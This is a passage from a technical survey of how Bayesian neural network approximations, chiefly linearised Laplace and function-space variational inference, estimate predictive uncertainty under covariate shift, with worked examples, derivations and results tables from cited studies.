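Fifen and colleagues say that Kronecker factors underestimate the posterior variance, yet the total variance on test images was 44 and 59 per cent too high. The two-weight example suggests how both can be true. The approximation can inflate the variance in directions that the data constrain while removing it in others, and ordinary test images depend mostly on the constrained directions.

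On Fashion-MNIST, the best possible projection onto 1,000 directions, with zero variance outside them, had a KL divergence of 1.44. Adding the prior variance outside a subspace of that size raised the divergence to 4.55. It also raised the negative log-likelihood to 0.351, because many of the excluded directions were partly constrained. The trained network without any Laplace variance did better, at 0.261.

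On CIFAR-10, adding the prior variance to a low-rank approximation worked better than the corrected Lanczos method when both used few directions. With 20 directions, the KL divergence was 0.070, compared with 0.152 for the Lanczos method. The 200 images, with ten outputs each, can constrain at most 2,000 directions. That is 17 per cent of the number of weights in the smaller network but only 0.3 per cent in the CIFAR-10 network, where the prior variance is therefore correct in almost every direction.

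The correction gave each remaining direction 93 to 98 per cent of the prior variance on Fashion-MNIST and 99.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. Plain truncation therefore discards almost nothing but prior variance, which predictions on shifted inputs are the most likely to depend on.

Predictive scores on ordinary test images barely reflect these differences. On Fashion-MNIST, the negative log-likelihood was 0.250 for both the exact and the corrected method, 0.254 for the diagonal and 0.260 for Kronecker factors. A user who compares approximations only by these scores could easily choose one that is overconfident under covariate shift.

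### Sampling without the matrix

One can also draw weights from the Gaussian posterior without computing its covariance. For regression, draw $w_0$ from the prior and a noise value $\varepsilon_n$ with variance $\sigma^2$ for each training example, then solve

$$w_s=\arg\min_w\ \frac1{2\sigma^2}\sum_n\big(J_nw-\varepsilon_n\big)^2+\frac\lambda2\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2.$$

The solution is $\Sigma(\lambda w_0+\sum_nJ_n^\top\varepsilon_n/\sigma^2)$. Its covariance is $\Sigma(\lambda I+G)\Sigma=\Sigma$, which is exactly the posterior covariance. The variance of $J(x)w_s$ over many samples therefore estimates $V(x)$. With 50 samples, the standard error is about 20 per cent of $V(x)$.

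In an unconstrained direction, the solution keeps the component of $w_0$ unchanged, which preserves the prior variance. An optimiser that starts at $w_0$ has the correct component from the first step. If it starts at zero, only the penalty moves the weights in that direction. This takes many steps when $\lambda$ is small, and stopping early leaves too little variance.

A variant ignores the noise and projects each $w_0$ onto the directions that leave all training outputs unchanged, so the samples vary only in those directions. It can compute the projection one batch at a time, cycling through the batches until the result converges.

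## Predictions and variance away from the training data

Under covariate shift, directions in weight space that the training data did not constrain can start to affect the output. Averaging the original network's outputs over these directions can change the prediction and sometimes makes it worse. The linearised network keeps the trained network's prediction and adds variance, although not every shift increases that variance.

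### When averaging lowers accuracy

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the closest computable approximation to the posterior for small networks, but its predictions can be poor on shifted data. Izmailov and colleagues cite an earlier result for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more than five percentage points more accurate than the MAP estimate. On the most heavily pixelated images, which a person could still recognise, it scored 44 per cent, against 69 per cent for the MAP estimate.

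They then tested smaller networks on a range of corruptions. A fully connected network trained on MNIST had these accuracies:

| | Ordinary digits | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 98.5% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.2% | 43.2% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

Mean-field variational inference fits a Gaussian in which all weights are independent. It approximates the posterior less closely than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does, but its predictions were more accurate on all three corruptions.

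Very small training sets had a similar effect. With 50 training digits, the averaged network scored 53.4 per cent on ordinary test digits and the MAP estimate scored 66.4 per cent. With 1,000 training digits, the two scores were level.

For a small convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-10, the averaged predictions' likelihood and calibration were better than the MAP estimate's on average, but much worse than a deep ensemble's under heavy corruption.

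### Weights that keep their prior

The corner pixels of MNIST digits are black, with value zero, in every training image. Izmailov and colleagues call them dead pixels and prove that the training data contain no information about the weights attached to them.

Let $w$ be the weight from a dead pixel to one hidden unit, let $r$ be all the other weights, and suppose the prior treats the two as independent. In every training image the network multiplies $w$ by zero, so the likelihood depends only on $r$. Bayes' rule gives

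$$p(w,r\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;p(\mathcal D\mid r)\,p(r)\,p(w).$$

The posterior is a product of one factor in $r$ and one in $w$, so $w$ is independent of the other weights and its posterior equals its prior, $p(w)$. The MAP estimate sets $w$ to the peak of the prior, which is zero for the usual Gaussian.

If noise lights up the pixel at test time, the MAP prediction does not change, because the weight is zero. Each posterior sample, however, multiplies the pixel by a different random weight. In a linear network these contributions would cancel in the average. The ReLU prevents this by removing negative values. Suppose a hidden unit receives 1 from the rest of the image and its output enters the next layer with weight 0.5. With a standard normal $w$ and a pixel value of $c$, the averaged output is

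$$0.5\;\mathbb E\big[\text{ReLU}(1+cw)\big]=0.5\,\big[\Phi(1/c)+c\,\varphi(1/c)\big],$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. This rises from 0.50 with the pixel off to 0.54 at $c=1$ and 2.25 at $c=10$. A hundred dead pixels of value 1 have the same effect as one of value 10, because the variances of their independent weights add up.

The result extends to any linear dependence among the inputs. Suppose every training image satisfies $a^\top x=0$ for some vector $a$ of length 1. Rotate the input axes so that $a$ becomes the first axis, and rotate the first-layer weights in the same way. An independent Gaussian prior with equal variances is unchanged by the rotation, and the first rotated input is zero in every training image, like a dead pixel. The weights along $a$ therefore have the same posterior as prior, and the MAP estimate sets them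 to zero. If the dependence includes a constant, as in $a^\top x=a_0$, the argument still holds if the bias is treated as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1.

For example, if all the training photographs are grey, their red, green and blue values are equal at each pixel, so training doesn't determine the weights on the differences between colours. A slight tint at test time makes those differences nonzero, so the undetermined weights can affect the prediction.

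A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image, so a dead pixel in one place need not matter. A dependence matters only if all the small patches the filter covers share it. Moving a digit leaves its patches much the same, whereas noise creates patches unlike any in training. This fits the results, in which the averaged network handled shifted, rotated and rescaled digits better than noisy ones.

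Izmailov and colleagues also tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST test digits along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The averaged network lost accuracy, while the MAP estimate lost hardly any. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

Ensembles avoid the problem because each member is approximately a MAP estimate. Mean-field inference avoids most of it because it cannot represent a combination of weights that varies freely while the individual weights stay constrained. For single dead pixels, however, it can match the prior over the pixel's weights exactly, so it has the same fault as the true posterior.

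The MAP estimate's robustness also depends on a weight penalty or small starting weights. Without the penalty, the weight on a dead pixel stays at its random starting value. This did little harm in practice because networks usually start with small weights, but larger starting weights lowered accuracy on most corruptions.

### A prior that follows the training inputs

To keep these unconstrained weights small, Izmailov and colleagues propose a different prior for the first layer:

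$$w\sim\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha S+\varepsilon I),$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction in which the inputs never vary, $S$ contributes nothing and the prior variance is only $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the weight of a dead pixel has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, and the averaged output in the example above is 0.54 at $c=10$ instead of 2.25. The prior depends on the training inputs but not on their labels.

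For a convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent, and under impulse noise from 90.7 to 96.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10 it made the averaged network competitive with a deep ensemble overall, though still less accurate than the MAP estimate on images with altered contrast.

The first prior did little to improve accuracy on brightened or foggy digits. Those corruptions raise the average pixel value, and adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of the filter's weights. If that sum is negative enough, the ReLU outputs zero everywhere and the feature is lost. A second prior, which favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero, greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions but did not help with Gaussian noise.

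The covariance-based prior can also make predictions worse. In one experiment, ten pixels of each training image encoded the correct label, but no pixels in the test images did. A fully connected network scored 90.8 per cent with the ordinary Gaussian prior and 87.0 per cent with the new one, below the MAP estimate's 88.7 per cent. The label-encoding pixels vary a lot in training, so the prior allows them large weights. It guards against inputs that vary too little in training to constrain their weights, but not against inputs that predict the label only in the training data.

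*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) lets the prior depend on the test input as well. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the posterior over the weights is the same for every test input. With this prior, the posterior changes with the test input, so it can become wider for an input unlike the training data. The method approximates that posterior by variational inference, using a set of environments that represent possible shifts.

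In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) keep a single MAP value for every weight and multiply each hidden unit's signals by random factors. The weight of a dead pixel can then stay at zero. They argue that the random factors act like corruptions of the image. If a real corruption changes a layer's output no more than the factors did during training, the network has already learned to give the right label.

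Trinh and colleagues trained two versions of a network on CIFAR-10, one of which started with random factors twice as widely spread as the other's. That version had a lower negative log-likelihood on clean images and at all five levels of corruption. Each version performed better on corruptions derived from its own random factors than on those derived from the other's, so the protection depends on how closely the real shift resembles the simulated one. Ordinary variational training tends to narrow the spread of the factors, so Trinh and colleagues add a term to the objective that rewards a wider spread.

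### What linearisation changes

In the linearised network, the average output over the Gaussian posterior is

$$\mathbb E\big[f(x,w^*)+J(x)(w-w^*)\big]=f(x,w^*),$$

because the average of $w-w^*$ is zero. The mean output is therefore the trained network's output at every input, shifted or not. Izmailov and colleagues make the same point about Bayesian linear regression and Gaussian process regression, in which the averaged and MAP predictions coincide.

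A newly active dead pixel now adds variance without moving the mean. The derivative of the output with respect to the pixel's weight is the pixel value times the downstream slope, which is the rate at which the output changes with the hidden unit's input. With a pixel value of 1, a slope of 0.5 and a prior variance of 1, the added variance is $(1\times0.5)^2\times1=0.25$. The table compares this with exact averaging in the earlier example, with all other weights held fixed.

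| Pixel value | Exact mean | Exact variance | Linearised mean | Linearised variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 9.54 | 0.50 | 25 |

The linearised mean is more robust here because the linear approximation wrongly leaves out the movement of the exact posterior average. The stable accuracy of linearised Laplace under covariate shift therefore comes from the trained network, and its predictions repeat any mistakes that network makes on the shifted data.

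This result assumes a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) instead centres the Gaussian on the best weights for the linearised network, so the mean prediction can differ from the trained network's output if training stopped early.

When there are more than two classes, the decision can change even if the mean logits do not, because a new input can add more variance to one class than to another. Suppose three classes have mean logits of 0, 0.5 and 0.4, and the first logit has a variance of 25 while the others have none. The trained network chooses the second class, with a probability of 0.40. Averaging over the Gaussian gives the first class a probability of about 0.41 and the second 0.31, so the decision changes. The per-class probit formula does not capture this change, because it rescales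 a logit of 0 to 0 and leaves all three probabilities as they were.

The extra variance can also be excessive. In the example, a hundred newly active dead pixels of value 1 add a variance of 25, which lowers the confidence for a logit of 2 from 0.88 to 0.65. That loss of confidence is unwarranted if the pixels are harmless specks around a legible digit. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good method should not become highly uncertain about an image that is slightly unusual but still clearly recognisable. Using their covariance-based prior in the linearised network, with $\varepsilon=0.01$, would cut the added variance to a hundredth. The cut would be the same whether or not the new pixels carried useful information, so it would also reduce uncertainty that was warranted.

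### Gaps between clusters of data

Covariate shift can place inputs in a gap within the range of the training data, for example on mild days when a model has data only from cold and hot ones. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) studied such gaps in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, first with noisy samples of a sine wave in two separate clusters. Linearised Laplace and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were both confident near the clusters and less certain between them. Mean-field variational inference was about as certain in the gap as at the data.

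They prove why this must happen in a simplified case. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, fixed first-layer weights $u_i$ and biases $b_i$, and independent random output weights $v_i$. Leaving aside a constant for the output bias, its variance at input $x$ is

$$\text{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i\text{Var}(v_i)\,\text{ReLU}(u_ix+b_i)^2.$$

Each squared ReLU is a convex function of $x$, and so is their sum. If the variance is 0.1 at $x=-1$ and at $x=1$, it cannot exceed 0.1 anywhere between them. When Foong and colleagues allowed dependence between the output weights, the variance rose in the gap. The formula also applies to last-layer Laplace in such a network if the method keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. An approximation that reduces computation can therefore also remove the extra uncertainty in a gap.

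Dependence between the weights matters because many curves pass through both clusters but bend at different places between them. Moving the bend without worsening the fit requires several weights to change together. If the weights vary independently, moving the bend also changes the predictions at the data. Mean-field inference avoids that by making the weights' variances small. The lack of dependence therefore makes it overconfident in a gap, although it preserved its accuracy on corrupted digits.

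To test on real data, Foong and colleagues sorted the examples in standard regression datasets by one input variable and held out the middle third as the test set. They repeated this for every input variable. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on two of the datasets for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units.

| | Energy, random split | Energy, gap | Naval, random split | Naval, gap |
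|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 1.12 | 104.5 | −5.48 | 260.3 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.82 | 100.2 | −5.79 | 385.3 |
| Variational inference, full covariance | 1.76 | 9.2 | −3.37 | −2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.82 | 6.5 | −6.40 | 15.7 |
| Sampled Laplace | 2.77 | 14.1 | −3.19 | −2.2 |

Foong and colleagues conclude that only linearised Laplace does well on random splits while avoiding catastrophic results in the gaps. This overstates how well it did on the naval dataset. The rise from −6.4 to 15.7 suggests errors of several predicted standard deviations, and two methods with a poorer fit on the random split did much better in the gap. On the seven other datasets, linearised Laplace and mean-field inference performed about equally. Linearised Laplace can therefore greatly reduce overconfidence in a gap, but its variance there can still be far too small.

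The linearised networks in this test used tanh because ReLU units could give almost identical inputs quite different predictive variances. At the input where a ReLU unit switches on, the derivative of the output with respect to the unit's bias jumps from zero to the unit's outgoing weight, and the variance jumps with it.

### Confidence far from the data

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is a linear function plus a constant in each. If one multiplies an input $x$ by an ever larger number $\delta$, the result eventually stays within a single region, a lemma that *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, also uses. In that region, a two-class network has logit

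$$f(\delta x)=\delta\,u^\top x+c$$

for some vector $u$ and constant $c$. Unless $u^\top x$ is zero, the logit grows without limit and the confidence of the trained network approaches 1, however little the training data say about such inputs.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that a Gaussian over the weights changes this limit. Both $u$ and $c$ depend on the weights, so the Jacobian is $J(\delta x)=\delta g+h$, where $g$ is the derivative of $u^\top x$ and $h$ that of $c$. For large $\delta$ the variance is therefore about $\delta^2g\Sigma g^\top$. Inserting the mean and variance into the probit formula gives

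$$\frac{f(\delta x)}{\sqrt{1+\pi V(\delta x)/8}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{u^\top x}{\sqrt{\pi\,g\Sigma g^\top/8}}.$$

The factor $\delta$ in the mean cancels the same factor in the standard deviation, so the effective logit has a finite limit and the confidence stays below 1. The argument requires $g\Sigma g^\top$ to be positive. It also holds when only the last layer has a Gaussian distribution.

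A limit below 1 can still be very close to 1. Suppose a logit has mean $d$ at distance $d$ from the origin. The table gives the confidence for several values of the logit's variance. In the earlier two-weight network, the logit has posterior variance $2d^2/21$ and prior variance $2d^2$. The text below the table explains the last column.

| Distance $d$ | No variance | Variance $2d^2/21$ | Variance $2d^2$ | Variance $2d^2/21+d^3/3$ |
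|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.679 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.931 | 0.742 | 0.796 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.754 | 0.702 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.756 | 0.569 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.994 | 0.756 | 0.5 |

A single observation raises the limiting confidence from about 0.76 to 0.994. The probit formula underestimates this overconfidence, since the exact average with variance $2d^2/21$ approaches 0.9994. A wider prior lowers the confidence, but also lowers it near the training data.

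Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance to give high confidence on ordinary validation images and low confidence on random noise. They then tested the methods on noise images multiplied by 100. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace lowered the average confidence on these inputs from 98.9 to 50.6 per cent, close to the ideal of 50. It also lowered confidence on ordinary test images, from 96.3 to 76.4 per cent. The improvement on noise is probably due in part to tuning the prior variance on noise.

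The theorem covers only two classes, and the results with ten were uneven. On noise multiplied by 2,000, last-layer Laplace had an average confidence of 17.4 per cent when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, but 99.9 per cent when it was trained on MNIST. A Kronecker approximation over all layers gave 61.8 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 55.6 per cent for MNIST, so neither method was better in both cases.

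The follow-up paper *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a random function whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the origin. In one dimension, this function can be built from ReLU units placed at regular intervals along a line, all pointing away from the origin, with independent Gaussian output weights. The variance of their sum grows with distance because more units are active further out, and it approaches $\sigma^2|x|^3/3$ as the units become infinitely dense. The standard deviation then grows faster than the mean, so the confidence falls to one half, as the last column of the table shows for $\sigma^2=1$. Adding the function requires no retraining and leaves the mean output unchanged, but users have to centre and scale the inputs so that the extra variance is negligible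 at the training data.

These limits describe inputs that move arbitrarily far from the origin. Blurring or pixelating a photograph cannot move it that far, because pixel values have a fixed range, and multiplying an image by 2,000 takes it outside that range. Distance from the origin is also a poor guide to whether the training data determine the label. A method can satisfy the theorem and still be overconfident on photographs from a new hospital.

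### Shifts that the variance misses

Three weaknesses of the linearised variance matter at more ordinary inputs. The first is that units that are inactive at the new input add no variance. The two-weight network has zero variance for negative inputs because its only unit is off there. The guarantee for distant inputs also fails in such cases, because $g$ is zero. A unit that was off throughout training but switches on at the new input does not cause this problem, because its outgoing weight has kept its prior variance, as a dead pixel's weight does, and now contributes to the output.

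The second weakness arises when the features do not change with the property that has shifted. For example, training sets a dead pixel's weight to zero, so switching the pixel on changes neither the last-layer features nor the variance that the last-layer method computes from them. The full method adds 0.25 to the variance because it counts the uncertainty in the first-layer weight. Gillis and Trappenberg note that most practical Laplace methods are last-layer methods. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), a study of sleep-stage classifiers, includes Laplace in its last-layer form and takes the prior variance from MAP training.

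Keeping all the layers does not always solve this. If the first step converts photographs to greyscale, a colour change that preserves brightness cannot affect the Jacobian. The variance also stays low if the network receives the changed property but the training data appear to determine its effect. In the experiment with ten misleading pixels, the training images contain strong evidence about the weights on those pixels, but all of it favours the wrong values.

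The third weakness is the error of the linear approximation. Kristiadi and colleagues note that this error grows with the square of the distance between the sampled and trained weights. It also depends on the input. In the dead-pixel table, linearisation overstates the variance by about a third at a pixel value of 1 and by a factor of 2.6 at a value of 10, while the gap between the two means widens from 0.04 to 1.75. For negative inputs in the two-weight network, linearisation understates the variance. Multiplying every variance by the same constant therefore can't correct the error.

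*Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear $\ell^2$-regularized least squares* (2025) points out that the justification for linearised Laplace intervals is asymptotic and relies on the Laplace approximation, and that the intervals may be unreliable at test points far from the training data. It develops bounds for individual test points that hold with high probability for a finite training set. Like linearised Laplace intervals, these bounds weight the test input by an inverse curvature matrix, but they do not require the posterior to be Gaussian.

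### Choosing new inputs in Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the input with the best outcome when each measurement takes a lot of time or money. It fits a model to the measurements so far, then picks the next input by a score that combines the predicted outcome with its uncertainty. The search moves away from its training data by design, so errors in the variance affect which inputs it tries.

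In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) compared linearised Laplace with a standard Gaussian process on three problems, each starting from 20 random inputs. Two were standard test functions of two variables. The third was to find a 784-pixel image as close as possible to a hidden MNIST digit. Linearised Laplace matched or beat the Gaussian process on all three. On the image problem, the Gaussian process did no better than random search, while linearised Laplace came close to the digit within a few steps. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the networks' more accurate predictions, so it is not strong evidence for the quality of the variance.

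All three problems had fixed limits on the inputs. Without limits, the search can run away. One common score is

$$\alpha(x)=f(x,w^*)+\beta\sqrt{V(x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the reward for uncertainty. Far from the data, a ReLU network's prediction and its standard deviation both change linearly with distance. In the two-weight network they are $x$ and $0.31x$ for positive inputs, so with $\beta=1$ the score is $1.31x$ and a larger input always looks better. In classification, a growing variance at least holds the confidence below 1. In regression nothing offsets the growth of the mean. The predictions of a standard Gaussian process return to the prior mean far from the data and its variance levels off, so its score levels off too.

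Kristiadi and colleagues recommend limiting the range of the inputs and spreading the first measurements at random within it, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They also suggest searching only near existing data or using other activation functions. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a smoother activation is not enough by itself. The measured output of a GELU network diverged on both sides of the data, even though a single GELU unit, a smooth variant of ReLU, grows in one direction and flattens to zero in the other.

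A wider comparison, *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2023), found that infinitely wide networks, which learn no features, were especially useful in problems with many input variables. In these problems, a strong prior over functions helped more than features learned from few measurements.

Laplace methods are now used for such searches in chemistry. *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space* (2026) trains a network to predict docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule binds to a protein, and adds a Laplace approximation after training. All the search strategies it compares use the same network and approximation, so differences in their results come from the strategy, not the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

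## Variational inference on functions instead of weights

Linearised Laplace adds variance after a network is trained, whereas variational inference learns the uncertainty during training by fitting a distribution over weights instead of a single set. The usual penalty compares that distribution with a prior on the weights. Function-space variational inference compares the resulting distributions over functions, so training can favour uncertain predictions even at unlabelled inputs.

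### The objective

Let $q(w)$ be the adjustable distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Ordinary variational inference maximises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{weights}}(q)=\mathbb E_q[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)]-\text{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big),\qquad \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_q\Big[\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\Big].$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the labels, and the second penalises departures from the prior. Their difference equals the log marginal likelihood $\log p(\mathcal D)$ minus the KL divergence from $q$ to the exact posterior. It therefore never exceeds $\log p(\mathcal D)$, and maximising it over the family of $q$ minimises that divergence within the family.

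Now let $Q$ and $P$ be the distributions over functions that result from drawing weights from $q$ and $p$. The likelihood depends on the weights only through the function they compute, so the first term stays the same:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{functions}}(Q)=\mathbb E_Q[\log p(\mathcal D\mid f)]-\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

### Why the penalty on functions is never larger

The divergence between weight distributions splits into two parts:

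$$\text{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)=\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\Big[\text{KL}\big(q(w\mid f)\,\|\,p(w\mid f)\big)\Big].$$

The last term measures how differently $q$ and $p$ distribute probability among the sets of weights that compute the same function. It cannot be negative, so $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is at most $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, the divergence between the distributions over weights.

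Suppose the model $f(x)=(w_1+w_2)x$ has independent standard normal priors on its weights, and the approximate posterior $q$ treats them as independent normals with means 1 and −1 and variances of 1. The KL divergence between $q$ and the prior over weights is $\tfrac12(1^2+1^2)=1$. The slope $w_1+w_2$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2 under both, so the KL divergence between the distributions over functions is zero. Ordinary variational inference therefore penalises $q$ for differing from the prior over weights, even though both give the same predictions.

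As Burt and colleagues point out, the function-space objective is therefore at least as close to the log marginal likelihood as the weight-space objective for any given $q$. The two are equal if each function corresponds to only one set of weights, as in the straight-line model. The inequality requires $q$ and the prior to share an architecture. Burt and colleagues prove that the divergence is infinite between one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of different widths, and it is also infinite for most Gaussian process priors.

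### A supremum over finite sets of inputs

A function has infinitely many values, so $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ has no density formula to evaluate directly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that

$$\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sup_X\ \text{KL}(Q_X\,\|\,P_X),$$

where $X$ ranges over all finite sets of inputs, and $Q_X$ and $P_X$ are the distributions of the function's values at those inputs. The supremum is the smallest number that none of these divergences exceeds.

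The proof starts from a general definition of KL divergence, which divides the possible functions into finitely many groups, compares the groups' probabilities under $Q$ and $P$, and takes the supremum over all such divisions. Each group is defined by function values at no more than countably many inputs. The divergence computed on finite subsets of those inputs can come arbitrarily close to the full divergence, and adding an input to a subset never lowers the subset's divergence.

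The straight-line model shows how much the choice of inputs matters. With prior precision 0.5, noise variance 1 and one observation of 2 at $x=1$, the exact posterior has these divergences from the prior:

| Inputs in $X$ | Divergence |
|---|---|
| $x=-1$ | 0 |
| $x=3$ | 0.45 |
| $x=1$ | 0.72 |
| Any two different inputs | 0.72 |

The observation does not change the distribution of the function value at $x=-1$, because the values at 1 and −1 are independent under the prior. Two points determine a line, so any two inputs give the full divergence. The training input alone also gives it. Sun and colleagues show that the training inputs are enough for every exact posterior, because the posterior and prior have the same conditional distribution over all other values given the values at the training inputs.

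During training, however, $q$ is not yet the exact posterior, and a poor choice of inputs causes errors. If the penalty covers only $x=-1$, it does not limit the fit at $x=1$. The best prediction at $x=1$ under this objective has mean 2 and variance 0, whereas the exact posterior has mean 1.6 and variance 0.8. If the penalty covers only $x=1$, the prediction there is correct, but the objective does not depend on the prediction at $x=-1$. A model that predicts a wrong value at $x=-1$ with zero variance can then score as well as the exact posterior.

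### Sampling the inputs

Sun and colleagues first tried to find the supremum by searching for the inputs with the largest divergence while training the network, but the resulting networks generalised poorly. They argue that this happened because these inputs tend to lie near the training data, where the posterior differs most from the prior, so nothing pulls the network towards the prior elsewhere.

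They replaced the search with random sampling. Each training step uses some training inputs and some random points from the region where the network will make predictions. In most of their experiments, this region extended beyond the training data by half the data's range on each side. *Function-space Inference with Sparse Implicit Processes* (2021) also stresses that the points must cover both the training and the test regions. Under covariate shift, one therefore needs some idea of where the new inputs will lie.

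Such inputs, usually unlabelled, are called context points. Sun and colleagues call them measurement points and include training inputs among them. They prove that the objective stays below $\log p(\mathcal D)$ if the set contains every training input. With small batches, the set omits some training inputs, and the sampled divergence is generally too small. They therefore increase the weight on the divergence penalty. For batches of 20 from 1,000 examples, their rule multiplies the weight by 50.

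The density of a random network's outputs also has no formula, so Sun and colleagues estimate the gradient of the log density from samples. This allows any prior over functions that can be sampled, such as a distribution over random step functions.

In one experiment, a ReLU network was trained on 20 noisy points from the curve $2\sin(4x)$, with inputs between −2 and 2 and a gap in the middle. The prior favoured periodic functions, and each training step used 40 random context points from the range −5 to 5. The network continued the oscillation beyond the data much as an exact Gaussian process did, though with slightly less uncertainty. ReLU networks have no built-in periodicity, so the extrapolation came from the prior, and its success depended on the prior matching the true curve.

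When Burt and colleagues tested the approximations on linear models, every version with sampled inputs overfitted to some degree. Drawing new inputs at each step worked better than keeping one fixed set, but estimating gradients from samples tended to worsen the results.

### Two Gaussians at the context points

Rudner and colleagues avoid the gradient estimates by linearising the network, which makes the method practical for image networks with millions of weights. Let $q(w)$ have mean $\mu$ and diagonal covariance $\Sigma$, and let the prior have mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. They linearise the network about $\mu$ to approximate $Q$ and about $\mu_0$ to approximate $P$. At a set of context points $X$, both approximations are Gaussian:

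$$\tilde Q_X=\mathcal N\big(f(X,\mu),\,J_\mu\Sigma J_\mu^\top\big),\qquad \tilde P_X=\mathcal N\big(f(X,\mu_0),\,J_{\mu_0}\Sigma_0J_{\mu_0}^\top\big).$$

Here $J_\mu$ and $J_{\mu_0}$ are the Jacobians at the context points. Writing the means as $m_q,m_p$ and the covariances as $K_q,K_p$, for $d$ output values in total, the divergence is

$$\text{KL}(\tilde Q_X\,\|\,\tilde P_X)=\tfrac12\Big[\text{tr}(K_p^{-1}K_q)+(m_q-m_p)^\top K_p^{-1}(m_q-m_p)-d+\log\frac{\det K_p}{\det K_q}\Big].$$

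Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and random noise $\varepsilon$, and set the weights to $w=\mu+\sigma\odot\varepsilon$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviations and $\odot$ multiplies element by element.
2. Run the original network with these weights and compute the log-likelihood of the labels.
3. Draw several sets of context points, compute the divergence for each set and keep the largest.
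4. Subtract that divergence from the log-likelihood and follow the gradient with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

The linear approximation is used only to compute the penalty. Unlike in linearised Laplace, the training log-likelihood and the predictions both come from the original network with sampled weights. Sampled Laplace also uses the original network, but it underfits because its weight distribution is chosen without testing how well the sampled networks fit the data. In function-space variational inference, sampled weights that predict the training labels poorly lower the log-likelihood, so training shifts the distribution away from them.

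The averaged prediction can still differ from that of the mean weights, and the stability of linearised Laplace's mean under covariate shift no longer applies. If a dead pixel, one that is black in every training image, is also black in every context point, its weight affects neither term of the objective. The weight's mean and variance then stay at their starting values, and the prior has no influence on them.

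Computing $J_\mu\Sigma J_\mu^\top$ over all weights would take too long for a large network. Rudner and colleagues instead draw one sample of the weights in all but the last layer and add its linearised effect to the mean, so only the last layer contributes to the covariance. If that layer accounts for half the variance at a context point and the prior's Gaussian is exact, this approximation overstates the penalty by $\tfrac12\log2\approx0.35$ on average.

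### The penalty at one context point

Suppose the prior at a context point has mean 0 and variance 10. For one output with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the divergence reduces to

$$\tfrac12\Big[\frac v{10}+\frac{m^2}{10}-1+\log\frac{10}v\Big].$$

| Prediction at the context point | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Mean 4, variance 0.5 | 1.82 |
| Mean 0, variance 0.5 | 1.02 |
| Mean 4, variance 8 | 0.81 |
| Mean 0, variance 8 | 0.01 |

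If the output is a two-class logit, the prediction in the top row has about 97 per cent confidence, while the one in the bottom row has 50 per cent confidence and almost no penalty. Raising the variance from 0.5 to 8 without moving the mean removes more than half the penalty in the top row, so the network can reduce the penalty by becoming less certain as well as by changing its prediction.

### Results on images

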